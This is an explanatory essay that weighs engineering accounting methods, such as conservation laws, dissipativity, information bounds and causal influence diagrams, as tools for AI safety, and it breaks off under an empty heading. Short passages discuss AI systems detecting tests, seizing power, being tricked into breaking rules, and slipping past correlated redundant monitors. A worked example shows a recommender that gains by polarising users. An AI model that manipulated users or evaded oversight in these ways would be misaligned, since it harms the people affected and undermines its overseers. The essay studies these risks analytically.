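Physicists rely on conservation laws as much as engineers do, and sometimes reason in much the same way about what crosses a boundary. In the 1920s they found that electrons from certain radioactive nuclei carried away varying amounts of energy, usually less than the nucleus had lost. Either energy was not conserved, or something undetected was carrying away the rest. Wolfgang Pauli trusted the conservation law and in 1930 proposed an undetected particle, now called the neutrino, which experimenters detected in 1956.

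Engineers and physicists therefore more plausibly differ in how they organise what they know, since the contrast can't be one of content. Several of Vincenti's own sentences are about organisation. Even that difference is a matter of degree. Engineering LibreTexts notes that some physicists have also called for teaching their subject through systems and balances. Bernoulli and Euler, who supplied two of the earliest examples, would fit into a history of mathematics or physics as easily as one of engineering.

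Textbooks are also only indirect evidence of how people think. Authors leave out methods for lack of space, or because another course covers them. The edition that dropped control volumes shows what its author thought physics students needed, not a general difference in how physicists and engineers think.

A modest version of Vincenti's claim survives these objections. Physicists had the laws and could apply them to a region when they wanted to. Engineers made a real contribution, though not a new law of nature, by turning this occasional practice into a standard procedure. They did so because they repeatedly needed totals and many people had to calculate them.

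### Which of the reasons apply to AI?

AI developers only partly share engineers' need to predict performance, because they can often build the system and see what it does. Vincenti's book describes how the Wright brothers used theoretical analysis to reject some designs before building them, while their French contemporaries, who were less interested in analysis, had to choose between designs by trying to fly them. Theory is worth the effort when it is cheaper or safer than a trial. A developer who can train a small model, test it and train another has less reason to wait for a theory.

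Engineers have made much progress through organised trials. In another of Vincenti's cases, researchers had no adequate theory of propellers, so they systematically varied the features of a design and recorded how performance changed. Language model developers do something similar when they train a series of models of increasing size and extrapolate from the results.

Trials are a poor substitute for theory when a single failure would be unacceptable or when a system can detect that it is being tested. Many of the failures that alignment researchers fear most involve these conditions. Vincenti's first reason is therefore strong for rare, serious failures in a powerful system, though it is weak for everyday faults in a chatbot.

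His point about ordinary engineers also applies to AI. Only a few companies train the largest models, but many more build products on them, and most of these companies could not study a network's internals even if the methods were ready. A procedure that required only facts about inputs, outputs and the task would be useful to them. It would also let an outside inspector repeat the calculation.

But the engineers in Vincenti's story already had their laws. Newton's mechanics was more than two centuries old when Prandtl wrote his 1913 article, and the remaining task was to organise it. Researchers have no comparable laws for trained systems. The history of control volumes is some evidence that a strong practical need can lead people to organise existing knowledge, but not that it will lead them to find a missing law.

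### Can alignment borrow the methods of engineers?

Researchers also disagree about whether alignment can adopt engineering's wider safety practices. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that the wholesale rejection of other fields' practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, that would set out required behaviour and acceptable error for different uses of AI.

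Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, explains why he disagrees. Byrnes is an alignment researcher who previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm. Some of his colleagues there designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. By his account, engineers who build such things need to know:

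- exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about;
- what conditions it will meet, including vibration, heat and deliberate attack;
- how it works, through models that lead from the tolerances of the components to the performance of the whole;
- whether detailed measurements agree with those models, so that a surprising number can reveal something the models left out.

The probe's engineers could test for heat, vacuum and radiation separately, but they could not run a test in the sun's atmosphere. The sensor worked there the first time, and Byrnes attributes that success to this kind of understanding.

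Byrnes does not see how to meet the first requirement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that could do something like found and run an innovative company by itself. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a full specification for running Amazon in 1994, because the cloud computing business it later ran did not exist even as an idea. An AGI would likewise be valuable because it could do things its owners had not thought of. Byrnes still thinks that AGI eventually has to meet the standard of the solar probe, because the first time such systems have a real opportunity to seize power, nobody will get a second try. He guesses that the specification would describe the system's motives instead of its actions, but says he doesn't know how to write or verify one.

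Ordinary engineering sometimes begins without clear requirements, unlike Byrnes's examples of a sensor and a bridge. A chapter of Vincenti's book describes how American engineers learned to specify an aircraft's handling, which pilots could at first judge only by feel. The engineers worked out which variables mattered, built instruments, measured a range of aircraft and compared the measurements with the pilots' opinions. From this they produced specifications that a designer could meet. This partly supports Achiam, since a vague requirement at the beginning did not prevent a precise one later. But the engineers had aircraft to fly and pilots who could judge them, whereas people might not be able to tell whether a decision by Byrnes's imagined AGI was good.

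Some commenters on his essay thought that specifications were already working. One wrote that a large part of safety work on systems such as ChatGPT is writing down how the model should behave in all sorts of situations, and that the document grows as the models become more capable. Another suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a model resist certain attacks 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes replied that reliability in one setting is different from robustness to a change of setting. A car might perform almost perfectly on a warm, dry indoor track and fail at high speed in cold rain. As evidence that language models have this weakness, he pointed out that people could still trick every model into breaking its rules.

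Another suggestion was to specify only the outcomes to avoid. System safety authority Nancy Leveson has developed methods in which engineers identify an unwanted outcome and then the states of the system that could lead to it. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, the design has to keep the device from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. This requires much less than a complete description of good behaviour. But it is much harder to tell whether an AI system is about to deceive someone than whether a device is outdoors. Byrnes also objects that a capable system could satisfy the wording of any list of prohibitions while defeating its purpose. He says that if the system reliably followed the purpose, the list would need only one item.

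Redundancy is another engineering method that might be useful in AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) draws on its author's experience in oil refining and chemicals and discusses probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how often individual parts fail and combine the estimates to find how often the whole plant will fail. Suppose two AI systems check every proposed action, and each misses one dangerous action in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Independence is a poor assumption if they are copies of the same model, because they may miss the same actions, in which case the second check adds nothing. Applying the method to AI therefore requires evidence about how the failures are related.

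Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, has a more general reason for caution. He compares alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Scientists normally test a theory against the thing it describes, and engineers try a solution, watch it fail and improve it. Neither is possible with an AI system that does not exist yet. Shimi thinks alignment researchers can still use these methods, but that the methods lose some of their usual guarantees, so researchers have to argue that a result about a present system or a toy problem will carry over to the future one. He also recommends learning from theoretical computer science, where researchers prove results about whole classes of problems, including that a given technique can't solve a problem.

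The comparison with a future disease is less apt for deception or rule-breaking in current models, because developers can study these directly and try remedies. It still applies to systems much more capable than any that exist, because somebody has to justify extending results from current models to them.

An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues that a good outcome does not depend on deep understanding. It expresses doubt that researchers will solve alignment adequately before companies begin to use early AGI, and even more doubt that they would know if they had. It nevertheless argues that developers can "muddle through", and proposes a plan called Bumpers, which concentrates on catching and correcting misaligned systems. Byrnes would ask what happens when the situation changes so much that the system no longer behaves as it did when developers could still correct it. The two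 positions differ largely on how big that change will be and how much warning earlier failures will give.

Control-volume analysis lets an engineer extrapolate without the component-by-component models on Byrnes's list. For example, the limit on the propeller's efficiency applies even to untested blades, as long as the assumptions about the flow hold. To make a similar calculation about a trained system, a researcher would need a quantity that obeys the same law in use as in testing.

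## Is anything conserved when a system learns or acts?

The computers that run a trained system obey the same conservation laws as the air around a propeller. A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat whatever the model inside is doing, so an accurate energy balance at the walls of the building would not show whether the model was correcting an essay or writing malicious code.

A more useful conservation law would have to concern learning or behaviour directly. Researchers have proposed several candidates, and we can fairly test each one with the accounting questions about storage, transfer and creation.

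### A conserved quantity in training

The clearest examples come from gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the steps are infinitely small and the parameters slide smoothly down the slope of the loss. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, start with a model that has two parameters and multiplies its input by both:

*f*(*x*) = *abx*

Only the product *ab* affects the output. Call the slope of the loss with respect to this product *g*. A small increase in *a* raises the product by *b* times as much, so the slope with respect to *a* is *gb*. In the same way, the slope with respect to *b* is *ga*. Gradient flow moves each parameter against its own slope:

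d*a*/d*t* = −*gb* and d*b*/d*t* = −*ga*

The square *a*² therefore changes at the rate 2*a* × (−*gb*) = −2*gab*, and *b*² changes at the rate 2*b* × (−*ga*), which is also −2*gab*. Since the two rates are always equal, *a*² − *b*² stays constant.

Suppose training starts at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and the only training example asks for the output 6 when the input is 1. At the start, *a*² − *b*² = 3. If training succeeds, the product ends at 6. The only positive numbers with a product of 6 and squares that differ by 3 are about 2.77 and 2.16, so these must be the final values of *a* and *b*. We can find them without tracing the path training took, just as we didn't need to trace the eddies in the widening pipe.

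The accounting questions have clear answers for this quantity. The parameters store it, and nothing inside the model creates or destroys it. The data and the loss act on the model only through *g*, which changes both squares by the same amount, so nothing from outside can change the difference.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved a version for deep networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For each hidden unit, the sum of the squared parameters on its incoming connections minus the sum of the squared parameters on its outgoing connections stays constant under gradient flow. If developers start with small parameters, this difference starts small and stays small, which helps to explain why the layers of a trained network usually have parameters of similar size.

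These laws come from symmetries. Doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves the small model's output unchanged, and a ReLU unit has a similar symmetry between its incoming and outgoing parameters. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives a conservation law from each of three common symmetries and compares the result to Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conservation laws in physics.

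### Real training breaks the law

Actual training takes steps of finite size. With half the squared error as the loss, *g* in the example starts at 2 − 6 = −4. With a step size of 0.05, the first step moves *a* to 2.2 and *b* to 1.4, and the difference of their squares falls from 3 to 2.88. Each step multiplies this difference by 1 − (step size × *g*)². By the end of training, the difference is about 2.79, and the parameters are about 2.75 and 2.18. With steps a tenth the size, the difference would end at about 2.98.

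Larger steps can have a stronger effect. Neural networks often train at what researchers call the edge of stability, where the loss surface curves so sharply that each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and the parameters oscillate. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies the two-parameter model in this regime. Training can settle only where *a*² + *b*² is no more than 2 divided by the step size. At the endpoint of gradient flow, *a*² + *b*² is about 12.4, so a step size of 0.165 is too large for training to settle there. By the paper's formula, training with this step size can settle only where *a*² and *b*² differ by 1.71 or less. The oscillations push the two parameters towards equality. Hofmann (2026) also found this in *The Map Behind the Flow*. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros,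 2026) gives a formula for the drift in ReLU networks, but it applies only below the edge.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, pulls every parameter towards zero. It makes *a*² − *b*² shrink exponentially at a rate the developer chooses. The law is still almost as useful, because a balance can account for a known rate of decay. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) proved in *Transformative or Conservative?* that every conservation law of gradient flow has a rescaled counterpart when training includes weight decay.

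Kunin and colleagues combined these corrections and tested them on VGG-16, an image-recognition network, with ordinary settings. Their equations matched the measured values almost perfectly. For one group of parameters, the equation contains only the starting value, the weight decay and the time, so a developer could calculate the result before training. For the others, it also contains the size of the gradients, which someone has to record during training. Like the ozone balance for the factory, the equation for these parameters is correct but can't be used to predict the result without another theory.

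Changing the optimiser, the rule for turning slopes into steps, can disrupt conservation more. Adam, a widely used optimiser, gives each parameter its own step scale. Marcotte and colleagues analysed a simplified version that uses only the sign of each slope, so all the parameters move at the same speed. In the example, *a* and *b* both rise by 1, to 3 and 2. The difference of their squares goes from 3 to 5, while the difference between the parameters stays at 1. For wider linear networks, Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically and found that the simplified Adam conserved nothing.

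Freezing some of the parameters has a similar effect. *A Conservation Law for Equilibrium Propagation and Coupled Learning* (2026) proves a related law for physical networks, such as electrical circuits, that learn by adjusting their own components, and finds that the law fails when some components are left untrained. In the two-parameter model, if a developer fixes *b* at 1, *a* has to rise to 6, and the difference of squares rises from 3 to 35. Developers often freeze most of a language model when they adapt it to a new task.

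This law depends on how training updates the parameters, whereas mass is conserved whatever the fluid does. To use the law, an analyst has to know the optimiser, the step size and which parameters were trained. Developers have this information, but an outside inspector might not.

### Why these laws say little about conduct

The parameters in the example ended at about 2.77 and 2.16 under gradient flow, at 3 and 2 under simplified Adam, and at 6 and 1 with *b* frozen. All three trained models multiply their input by 6, so nobody could tell them apart by their inputs and outputs. The conservation law comes from a change in the parameters that doesn't affect the output, so the value of the conserved quantity mostly identifies which of many equivalent sets of parameters training reached.

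In some cases, the invariant does limit what the model can do. Suppose *a* and *b* both start at 1 and the target product is −6. Gradient flow treats the two parameters identically, so they stay equal and their product can't be negative. They shrink towards zero, and the model never learns the task. If *a* had started at 1.01, *b* could have passed through zero and training would have succeeded. Developers start training from random values partly to avoid such ties.

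In larger networks, the starting imbalance can also influence how fast training runs and which of several solutions it finds. Marcotte and colleagues call conservation laws a weak form of implicit bias, meaning a preference for some solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than the loss. But an optimiser can break a conservation law and still do well. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), the balance between two matrices drifted far more under the Muon optimiser than under ordinary gradient descent, yet Muon recovered the target matrix almost exactly.

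Marcotte and colleagues define a conservation law as one that holds for any training data. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a network and uses gradient flow to train one to refuse dangerous requests and the other to comply with them. Every quantity conserved under this definition would be the same in both copies, so these quantities cannot be used to tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

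Researchers are also unlikely to find a better law of the same kind, because several have proved that their lists of laws are complete. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) proves this for ReLU networks of any layout. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves it for many of the components of current language models. Tran, Bui and colleagues found laws for attention, the mechanism that lets a model combine information from different parts of a text, and for the SwiGLU units in many recent models. Blocks with two other smooth activation functions, GELU and SiLU, conserve nothing, although GELU was standard in earlier language models that worked well. Their proofs treat components separately and do not cover layer normalisation or deep stacks of layers.

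Tran and colleagues also trained language and vision models to test how well the laws hold in practice. The conserved quantities drifted in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the step size, as theory predicted. This is good evidence that the laws describe real networks under plain gradient descent, but it does not make them more informative about behaviour. A law about behaviour would have to depend on the data, and Tran and colleagues warn that allowing this can make the search for laws trivial or poorly defined.

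### Could a physics of learning do better?

Some researchers hope for a broader theory that would include these invariants as a small part. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a "learning mechanics" modelled on branches of physics, and its goals include rigorous foundations for AI safety. It notes that researchers already know a neural network's equations of motion, because they wrote the training rule, so the obstacle is complexity.

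The proposal resembles control-volume analysis in seeking laws for coarse totals, such as a network's overall loss, without following every parameter. But it favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous bounds on the worst case. That is sensible for a developer who wants to know how much a larger model will improve, but less helpful for preventing rare failures. A model that handles 99.99 percent of dangerous requests correctly still fails on a hundred in every million.

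*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between mathematical theories, which are rigorous but may assume ideal conditions, and physics-like theories, which need only be good enough approximations. Control-volume analysis has some of both, because it combines the exact momentum law with added assumptions that are approximate. Learning mechanics has many useful approximations but does not yet have an exact law that applies as broadly.

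### Accuracy that adds up to zero

Another kind of conservation law concerns performance on cases a learner has not seen. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. David Wolpert proved related results in the 1990s, some with William Macready, that are now known as no-free-lunch theorems. The conserved quantity is accuracy above chance on new cases, summed over all possible problems, and it is always zero.

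Suppose a learner has seen two cases, both with the label "yes", and has to predict the labels of two more. One learner expects the pattern to continue and predicts "yes" twice. A contrary learner predicts "no" twice. The unseen labels could be any of four combinations:

| True labels | Correct answers if the learner continues the pattern | Correct answers if the learner reverses it |
|---|---|---|
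| yes, yes | 2 | 0 |
| yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 out of 8 | 4 out of 8 |

Any other rule would also score 4 out of 8. Each unseen label is "yes" in half of the rows and "no" in the other half, so any guess is right in half of the rows.

The total counts each row once, however likely it is. If patterns usually continue, so that "yes, yes" has a probability of 70 percent and the other rows have 10 percent each, the first learner gets 80 percent of its answers right and the contrary one gets 20 percent. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* makes this objection to Schaffer. It accepts the law as true but argues that the law's way of adding up performance is relevant "only in a uniformly random universe", where past experience would be no guide to anything.

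Schaffer's law also differs from conservation of mass in that it holds only for the total over all problems, whereas mass balances in each pipe separately and an engineer can apply the law to a single pipe. A designer works on particular problems and needs to know when a given learner has the advantage. Harris, in *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*, notes that Schaffer's law implies that no learner is better in general, but that it does not show in which circumstances a given learner is better.

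The theorems do rule out proving that a system will do well on new inputs from its record on old ones alone, as with the sealed box that had a button and a lamp. Any such proof also needs an assumption about the task or about how the system learns.

An assumption of the second kind allows a more useful sum. AIhub's *A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021) describes one for kernel regression, a method that makes predictions from known examples according to how similar they are to the new case. The measure of similarity determines a set of basic patterns, each with a learnability between 0 and 1. The learnabilities add up to the number of training examples. With 100 examples, if the learnabilities of the simple patterns add up to 90, those of all the others add up to 10. A designer can change the similarity measure to favour the patterns that matter for the task.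 Language models are not kernel regressions, so this exact sum does not apply to them. Even in kernel regression, much of the total learnability could go to patterns that the designer didn't want.

### Limits on what a box can give back

We may not find an exact conservation law, but an inequality can still be useful, as the second law of thermodynamics was for the widening pipe. In 1972 the control theorist Jan Willems generalised this kind of reasoning to what he called dissipative systems.

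An analyst first chooses a supply rate, which is a formula for how fast something enters the system, written in terms of its inputs and outputs. Willems (2006), in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, gives voltage times current and force times velocity as examples, both of which are rates of energy supply. The analyst then looks for a storage function, which assigns an amount of the quantity to each internal state. According to the definition in van der Schaft (2017), in *Dissipative Systems Theory*, the system is dissipative if some storage function that is never negative satisfies

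storage later − storage earlier ≤ total supply in between

for every starting state and every allowed input. The system can lose some of what it receives but can't create any. Trentelman and Willems (1997), in *Storage Functions for Dissipative Linear Systems Are Quadratic State Functions*, describe this as "book-keeping of energy", which is close to Vincenti's phrase for control volumes.

Suppose an engineer supplies 2 amps at 5 volts for 10 seconds to a sealed electrical box with two terminals, putting in 100 joules. If the box had no stored energy at the start, it can never return more than 100 joules, whether it contains a capacitor, a motor with a flywheel or a heater. The engineer has to know how much energy the box held at the start to set this limit, because a hidden charged battery could let it return more.

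A system is passive if it is dissipative and the supply rate is its input multiplied by its output. Passive systems have the useful property that an engineer can connect two of them and get a passive whole. Suppose the outputs of the boxes are *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, and the outside world provides an input *e*. The first box receives *e* − *y*<sub>2</sub>, and the second receives *y*<sub>1</sub>. The total supply rate is

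(*e* − *y*<sub>2</sub>)*y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub> = *ey*<sub>1</sub>

The terms for the exchange between the boxes cancel, as internal forces do in a momentum balance, and only the supply from outside remains. If the boxes start with 30 and 20 joules and receive none from outside, they can never hold more than 50 joules between them. An engineer who knows that it takes 80 joules to burn out a component in the first box can conclude, without knowing how either box works, that the second box will not destroy it.

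The result depends on how the boxes are connected. If the first box received *e* + *y*<sub>2</sub>, the exchange terms would add instead of cancelling. The result also depends on a complete boundary. An amplifier puts out more power than its signal supplies because it draws the rest from a wall socket, so an engineer who left out the power cord would wrongly conclude that the amplifier had created energy.

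### Is there a supply rate for AI agents?

A similar theorem would be valuable for AI agents, here meaning language models that take actions through software, such as running programs or sending messages. Companies increasingly connect several agents, and testing each one separately does not show what the group will do. If each agent were passive with respect to some measure of potential harm, an inspector could draw a conclusion about the group from facts about its members.

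Nobody appears to have found a conserved quantity that also measures harm. Computing time is the easiest candidate. An agent can't use more than it receives, and two agents together can't use more than the sum of their allowances. But harm is not proportional to computing time, because an agent needs only a moment to issue a command that deletes a company's database.

Money has a similar weakness, and an agent might also earn or borrow more. An inspector could treat this money as an outside supply, like the power from the amplifier's cord, but would then have to watch every way the agent could get money.

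Access to systems is closer to what the inspector cares about, but it is not conserved the way energy is. A box that passes energy to another has less afterward, while an agent that sends another agent a password still has it. Total access has grown without any supply from outside, so the terms for the exchange do not cancel. The same problem affects knowledge and instructions, which are most of what language-model agents exchange. Software can enforce a version of conservation, for example with a token that works only once, and an inspector could then count tokens. This conservation would be a property of the access system and would hold only for actions that require a token.

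Even with the right supply rate, someone would have to show that a storage function exists. Engineers can often do this when they know a system's equations, especially for linear systems, where an output always changes in proportion to its input. A language model is far from linear. Its developers have its equations, but there are too many states and inputs to test an inequality for all of them, just as there are too many inputs to check the model's behaviour on each one.

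### How many bits does it take to steer?

A system that acts on the world also needs information about it. The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formalized this idea in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. Suppose a greenhouse faces eight kinds of weather, and its controller has two settings. Under either setting, each kind of weather produces a different temperature. Any one temperature can therefore result from at most two kinds of weather, one for each setting. So the eight kinds of weather must lead to at least four different temperatures, however the controller chooses its settings.

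Information theory expresses this with entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a variable's value is. Eight equally likely kinds of weather have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions can identify one of them. Choosing between two settings can remove at most 1 bit, so at least 2 bits of uncertainty about the temperature remain.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related bound in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. It compares closed-loop control, in which the controller observes the system before acting, with open-loop control, in which it doesn't:

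Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> ≤ Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> + *I*(*X*;*C*)

Here Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> is the entropy that the controller removes by observing the system, and Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> is the most that it could remove without observing it. The last term is the mutual information between the system's state *X* and the controller *C*, which is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains that each bit of information the controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy.

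A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has 1 bit of uncertainty. A controller can press a button that flips the lamp's state. If it presses without looking, the lamp is just as uncertain afterwards. With a perfect sensor, it can press only when the lamp is on, which ensures that the lamp ends up off and removes the whole bit. A sensor that is right 90 percent of the time provides about 0.53 bits of information, and the controller can remove exactly that much uncertainty. The lamp is then 90 percent likely to be off, and about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

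The bound holds for any controller, including a language model. To apply it, the analyst has to know which actions are available and how much information reaches the controller, but not how the controller works internally. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a successful use of similar reasoning in biology, where researchers used the number of signalling events to derive a limit on how closely a living cell can control the numbers of its molecules.

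A limit on information can also be useful for security. Suppose a safe has 1,024 equally likely combinations, and an agent gets one attempt to open it. If the only information it receives about the combination is a 3-bit message, there are eight possible messages, so its chance of success is at most 8 in 1,024, or about 0.8 percent, however capable it is. This limit doesn't hold if the agent gets more attempts or has another source of information. Anything relevant it learned in training counts as a source, so an analyst who measures only the messages it receives in use may set the limit too low.

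For a typical agent, the limits are much too loose. A document of 1,000 text fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry more than 15,000 bits. Most of those bits will be unrelated to the system the agent controls, but an analyst would struggle to show that fewer than ten are related.

Destruction often requires very little information. If the lamp had a master switch that turned it off whatever its state, the controller could remove the whole bit of entropy without a sensor. A command that wipes a disk works the same way, since it replaces any contents with blanks. This appears in the bound as a large Δ*H*<sub>open</sub>. Restricting what an agent can observe therefore does not protect the disk, and the owner has to take away the command instead.

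The bound applies equally to a controller that always turns the lamp off and one that always turns it on. Both need the same sensor and remove the same number of bits, so a helpful controller and a harmful one could have identical entropy accounts. A cap on KL divergence has the same gap, because it limits how far training can move a policy but not in which direction. To work out the direction, an analyst needs to know what the system gains from different outcomes and which of them its actions can affect.

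## Can a diagram of the task show what an agent will be driven to influence?

A causal influence diagram records what a system gains from different outcomes and which outcomes its actions can affect. An analyst draws it from a description of the task, without looking at the system's parameters. Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that incentives are among the main forces on an agent's behaviour, and that researchers can study them without fully understanding the agent's internals. If they are right, an analyst might be able to show from the task alone that a system has nothing to gain by manipulating its users.

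### Nodes and arrows

Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1980s to help people make choices. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them in the opposite direction, to predict a machine-learning system's behaviour from its objective. The diagram has three kinds of node:

- a decision node is a choice that the system makes;
- a utility node is something that the system's objective counts, such as a reward;
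- a chance node is any other variable in the task.

An arrow from one variable into a chance or utility node means changing the first variable can change the second. An arrow into a decision node means the system knows the first variable's value when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

Everitt and colleagues' main safety example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the system picks one kind of post and shows it in two rounds. Neutral posts get 0.5 expected clicks in each round, for a total of 1.0. Polarising posts get only 0.4 in the first round, but they change the user's opinions, which raises their expected clicks to 0.9 in the second. Their total is 1.3, so a system that maximises clicks will choose polarising posts.

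In the diagram, the choice of posts is the decision node, the user's opinion after the first round is a chance node, and the clicks in each round are utility nodes. Arrows lead from the posts to the opinion and to both rounds of clicks, and from the opinion to the second-round clicks.

The graph contains no numbers, so to calculate expected clicks an analyst needs a structural causal influence model. This adds a formula for each chance and utility node, and probabilities for any factors the graph leaves out. The decision node has no formula until someone supplies a policy. The method is useful because an analyst can answer some questions about incentives from the graph alone.

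### Learning, reacting and controlling

Everitt and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a variable can matter to a system. To see how they differ, suppose only four users in five are suggestible and react as described. The fifth is steady, so polarising posts don't change that user's opinions and earn 0.4 in both rounds. This adds a chance node for suggestibility to the diagram, with an arrow to the opinion.

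A variable has value of information if the system could score higher by learning it before choosing. A system that can't tell users apart does best by showing everyone polarising posts, which gets an average of 0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.20 clicks. If it could identify the steady users, it would show them neutral posts and get an average of 0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.24. The value of knowing a user's suggestibility is therefore 0.04 clicks.

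A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy reacts to some change in it. Once the system can observe suggestibility, turning a steady user into a suggestible one changes the posts the user sees. The concept also covers earlier causes, such as an upbringing that made the user suggestible.

A variable has value of control if the system would earn more by being able to set it. If the system could make every user suggestible, it would earn 1.30 instead of 1.24. But no arrow leads from the posts to suggestibility, so the system cannot do this.

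An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if it can influence the variable and benefits from doing so. To test for one, the analyst calculates what an optimal policy earns, then gives the variable the value it would have had under a different decision while keeping the decision's other effects. For a suggestible user, the optimal policy earns 1.3 clicks. If the system still showed polarising posts but the user held the opinion they would have had after seeing neutral posts, the second round would earn 0.4 clicks and the total would be 0.8. The other 0.5 clicks come from changing the user's opinion, so the system has an instrumental control incentive over that opinion.

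Each concept has a test that uses only the graph. A directed path is a route that follows the arrows forwards all the way.

| Concept | Meaning | Test in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The system would do better if it knew the variable | The variable could tell the system something new about a utility that the decision affects |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy reacts to the variable | A directed path leads from the variable to the decision, after the analyst deletes useless information arrows |
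| Value of control | The system would do better if it could set the variable | A directed path leads from the variable to a utility, after the same deletions |
| Instrumental control incentive | The system's decision affects its utility through the variable | A directed path leads from the decision through the variable to a utility |

The test for value of information is the most complicated, because information can travel against the arrows as well as along them. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a system that recommends how many calories to eat. It sees a step count and an estimate of walking distance based only on that count. The step count is a clue to the user's physical activity. The distance estimate adds nothing once the system has the step count, so the analyst can delete the arrow from the estimate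 to the decision.

Observations can also create a connection. A burglary and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm, and normally learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. But if the alarm is ringing, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. The graph test, called d-separation, covers both situations by checking every route between the variable and the utility, given what the system already observes.

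The test for an instrumental control incentive is simpler because it considers only cause and effect. A directed path must lead from the decision to the variable, and from there to a utility. Suggestibility fails the test because the decision can't change it. The recommender's electricity use might depend on the posts it chooses, but if electricity use doesn't affect the score, it fails too, because the system gains nothing by changing it.

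The difference between learning a variable and responding to it can matter to a designer. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school a student attends, which affects the student's education and, through it, the grade. Gender affects none of these. A predictor that knows the school gains nothing by also learning the student's race, so race has no value of information. Race does have a response incentive, because changing it would change the school and therefore the prediction.

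Hiding the school from the predictor removes the response incentive, but it also gives race value of information, because race becomes a useful clue to the quality of the student's education. A designer who hides the school must therefore check that no other input reveals race.

### What a path proves

Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that a variable that fails a test lacks the incentive that test checks for, whatever formulas and probabilities the analyst adds to the graph. Completeness means that if a variable passes, at least one set of formulas and probabilities produces the incentive, so no test that uses only the graph could rule out more.

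A proof in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) shows how weak a guarantee completeness is. The proof takes any directed path from the decision through a variable to a utility, makes each later node on the path copy the one before it, and sets all other nodes to zero. A decision of 1 then gives a utility of 1, while a decision of 0 gives 0. If the system decides on 1 but the variable takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the utility falls to 0. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the variable in this artificial model, and one such model is enough to prove the theorem.

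A path in the graph therefore shows only that an incentive is possible; the incentive may be small or absent. If changed users gave polarising posts 0.62 clicks instead of 0.9, the system would still polarise them, but would gain only 0.02 clicks by doing so. If they clicked as often as before on every kind of post, the system would choose neutral posts and have no incentive to affect opinions. An analyst who had not measured the users' reactions would draw the same graph in both cases.

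In 2019, Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that their graph tests could overestimate incentives, but they expected it to be rare for a path to exist without producing an incentive. Christopher Meek had proved a similar result in 1995 for statistical dependence between variables, and they thought it could probably be adapted. If so, there would be reason to expect some incentive wherever there is a path, though the incentive could be tiny.

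An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable and still do best by leaving it alone. Suppose polarising posts earned 0.4 and then 0.5, while neutral posts earned only 0.3 from users whose opinions had changed. The best policy would be to show neutral posts and earn 1.0. If the user's opinion changed anyway, neutral posts would earn only 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The opinion therefore meets the formal definition of an instrumental control incentive, but the system benefits from keeping it as it was. An analyst who finds a path needs at least rough numbers before deciding whether it is dangerous.

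The absence of a path is more informative than its presence, because without a path no choice of numbers can create the incentive. This is the part of the method that most resembles control-volume analysis, because the conclusion holds for every architecture and every set of parameters, provided that the graph is right and the system maximises the utility in it.

### Removing the path

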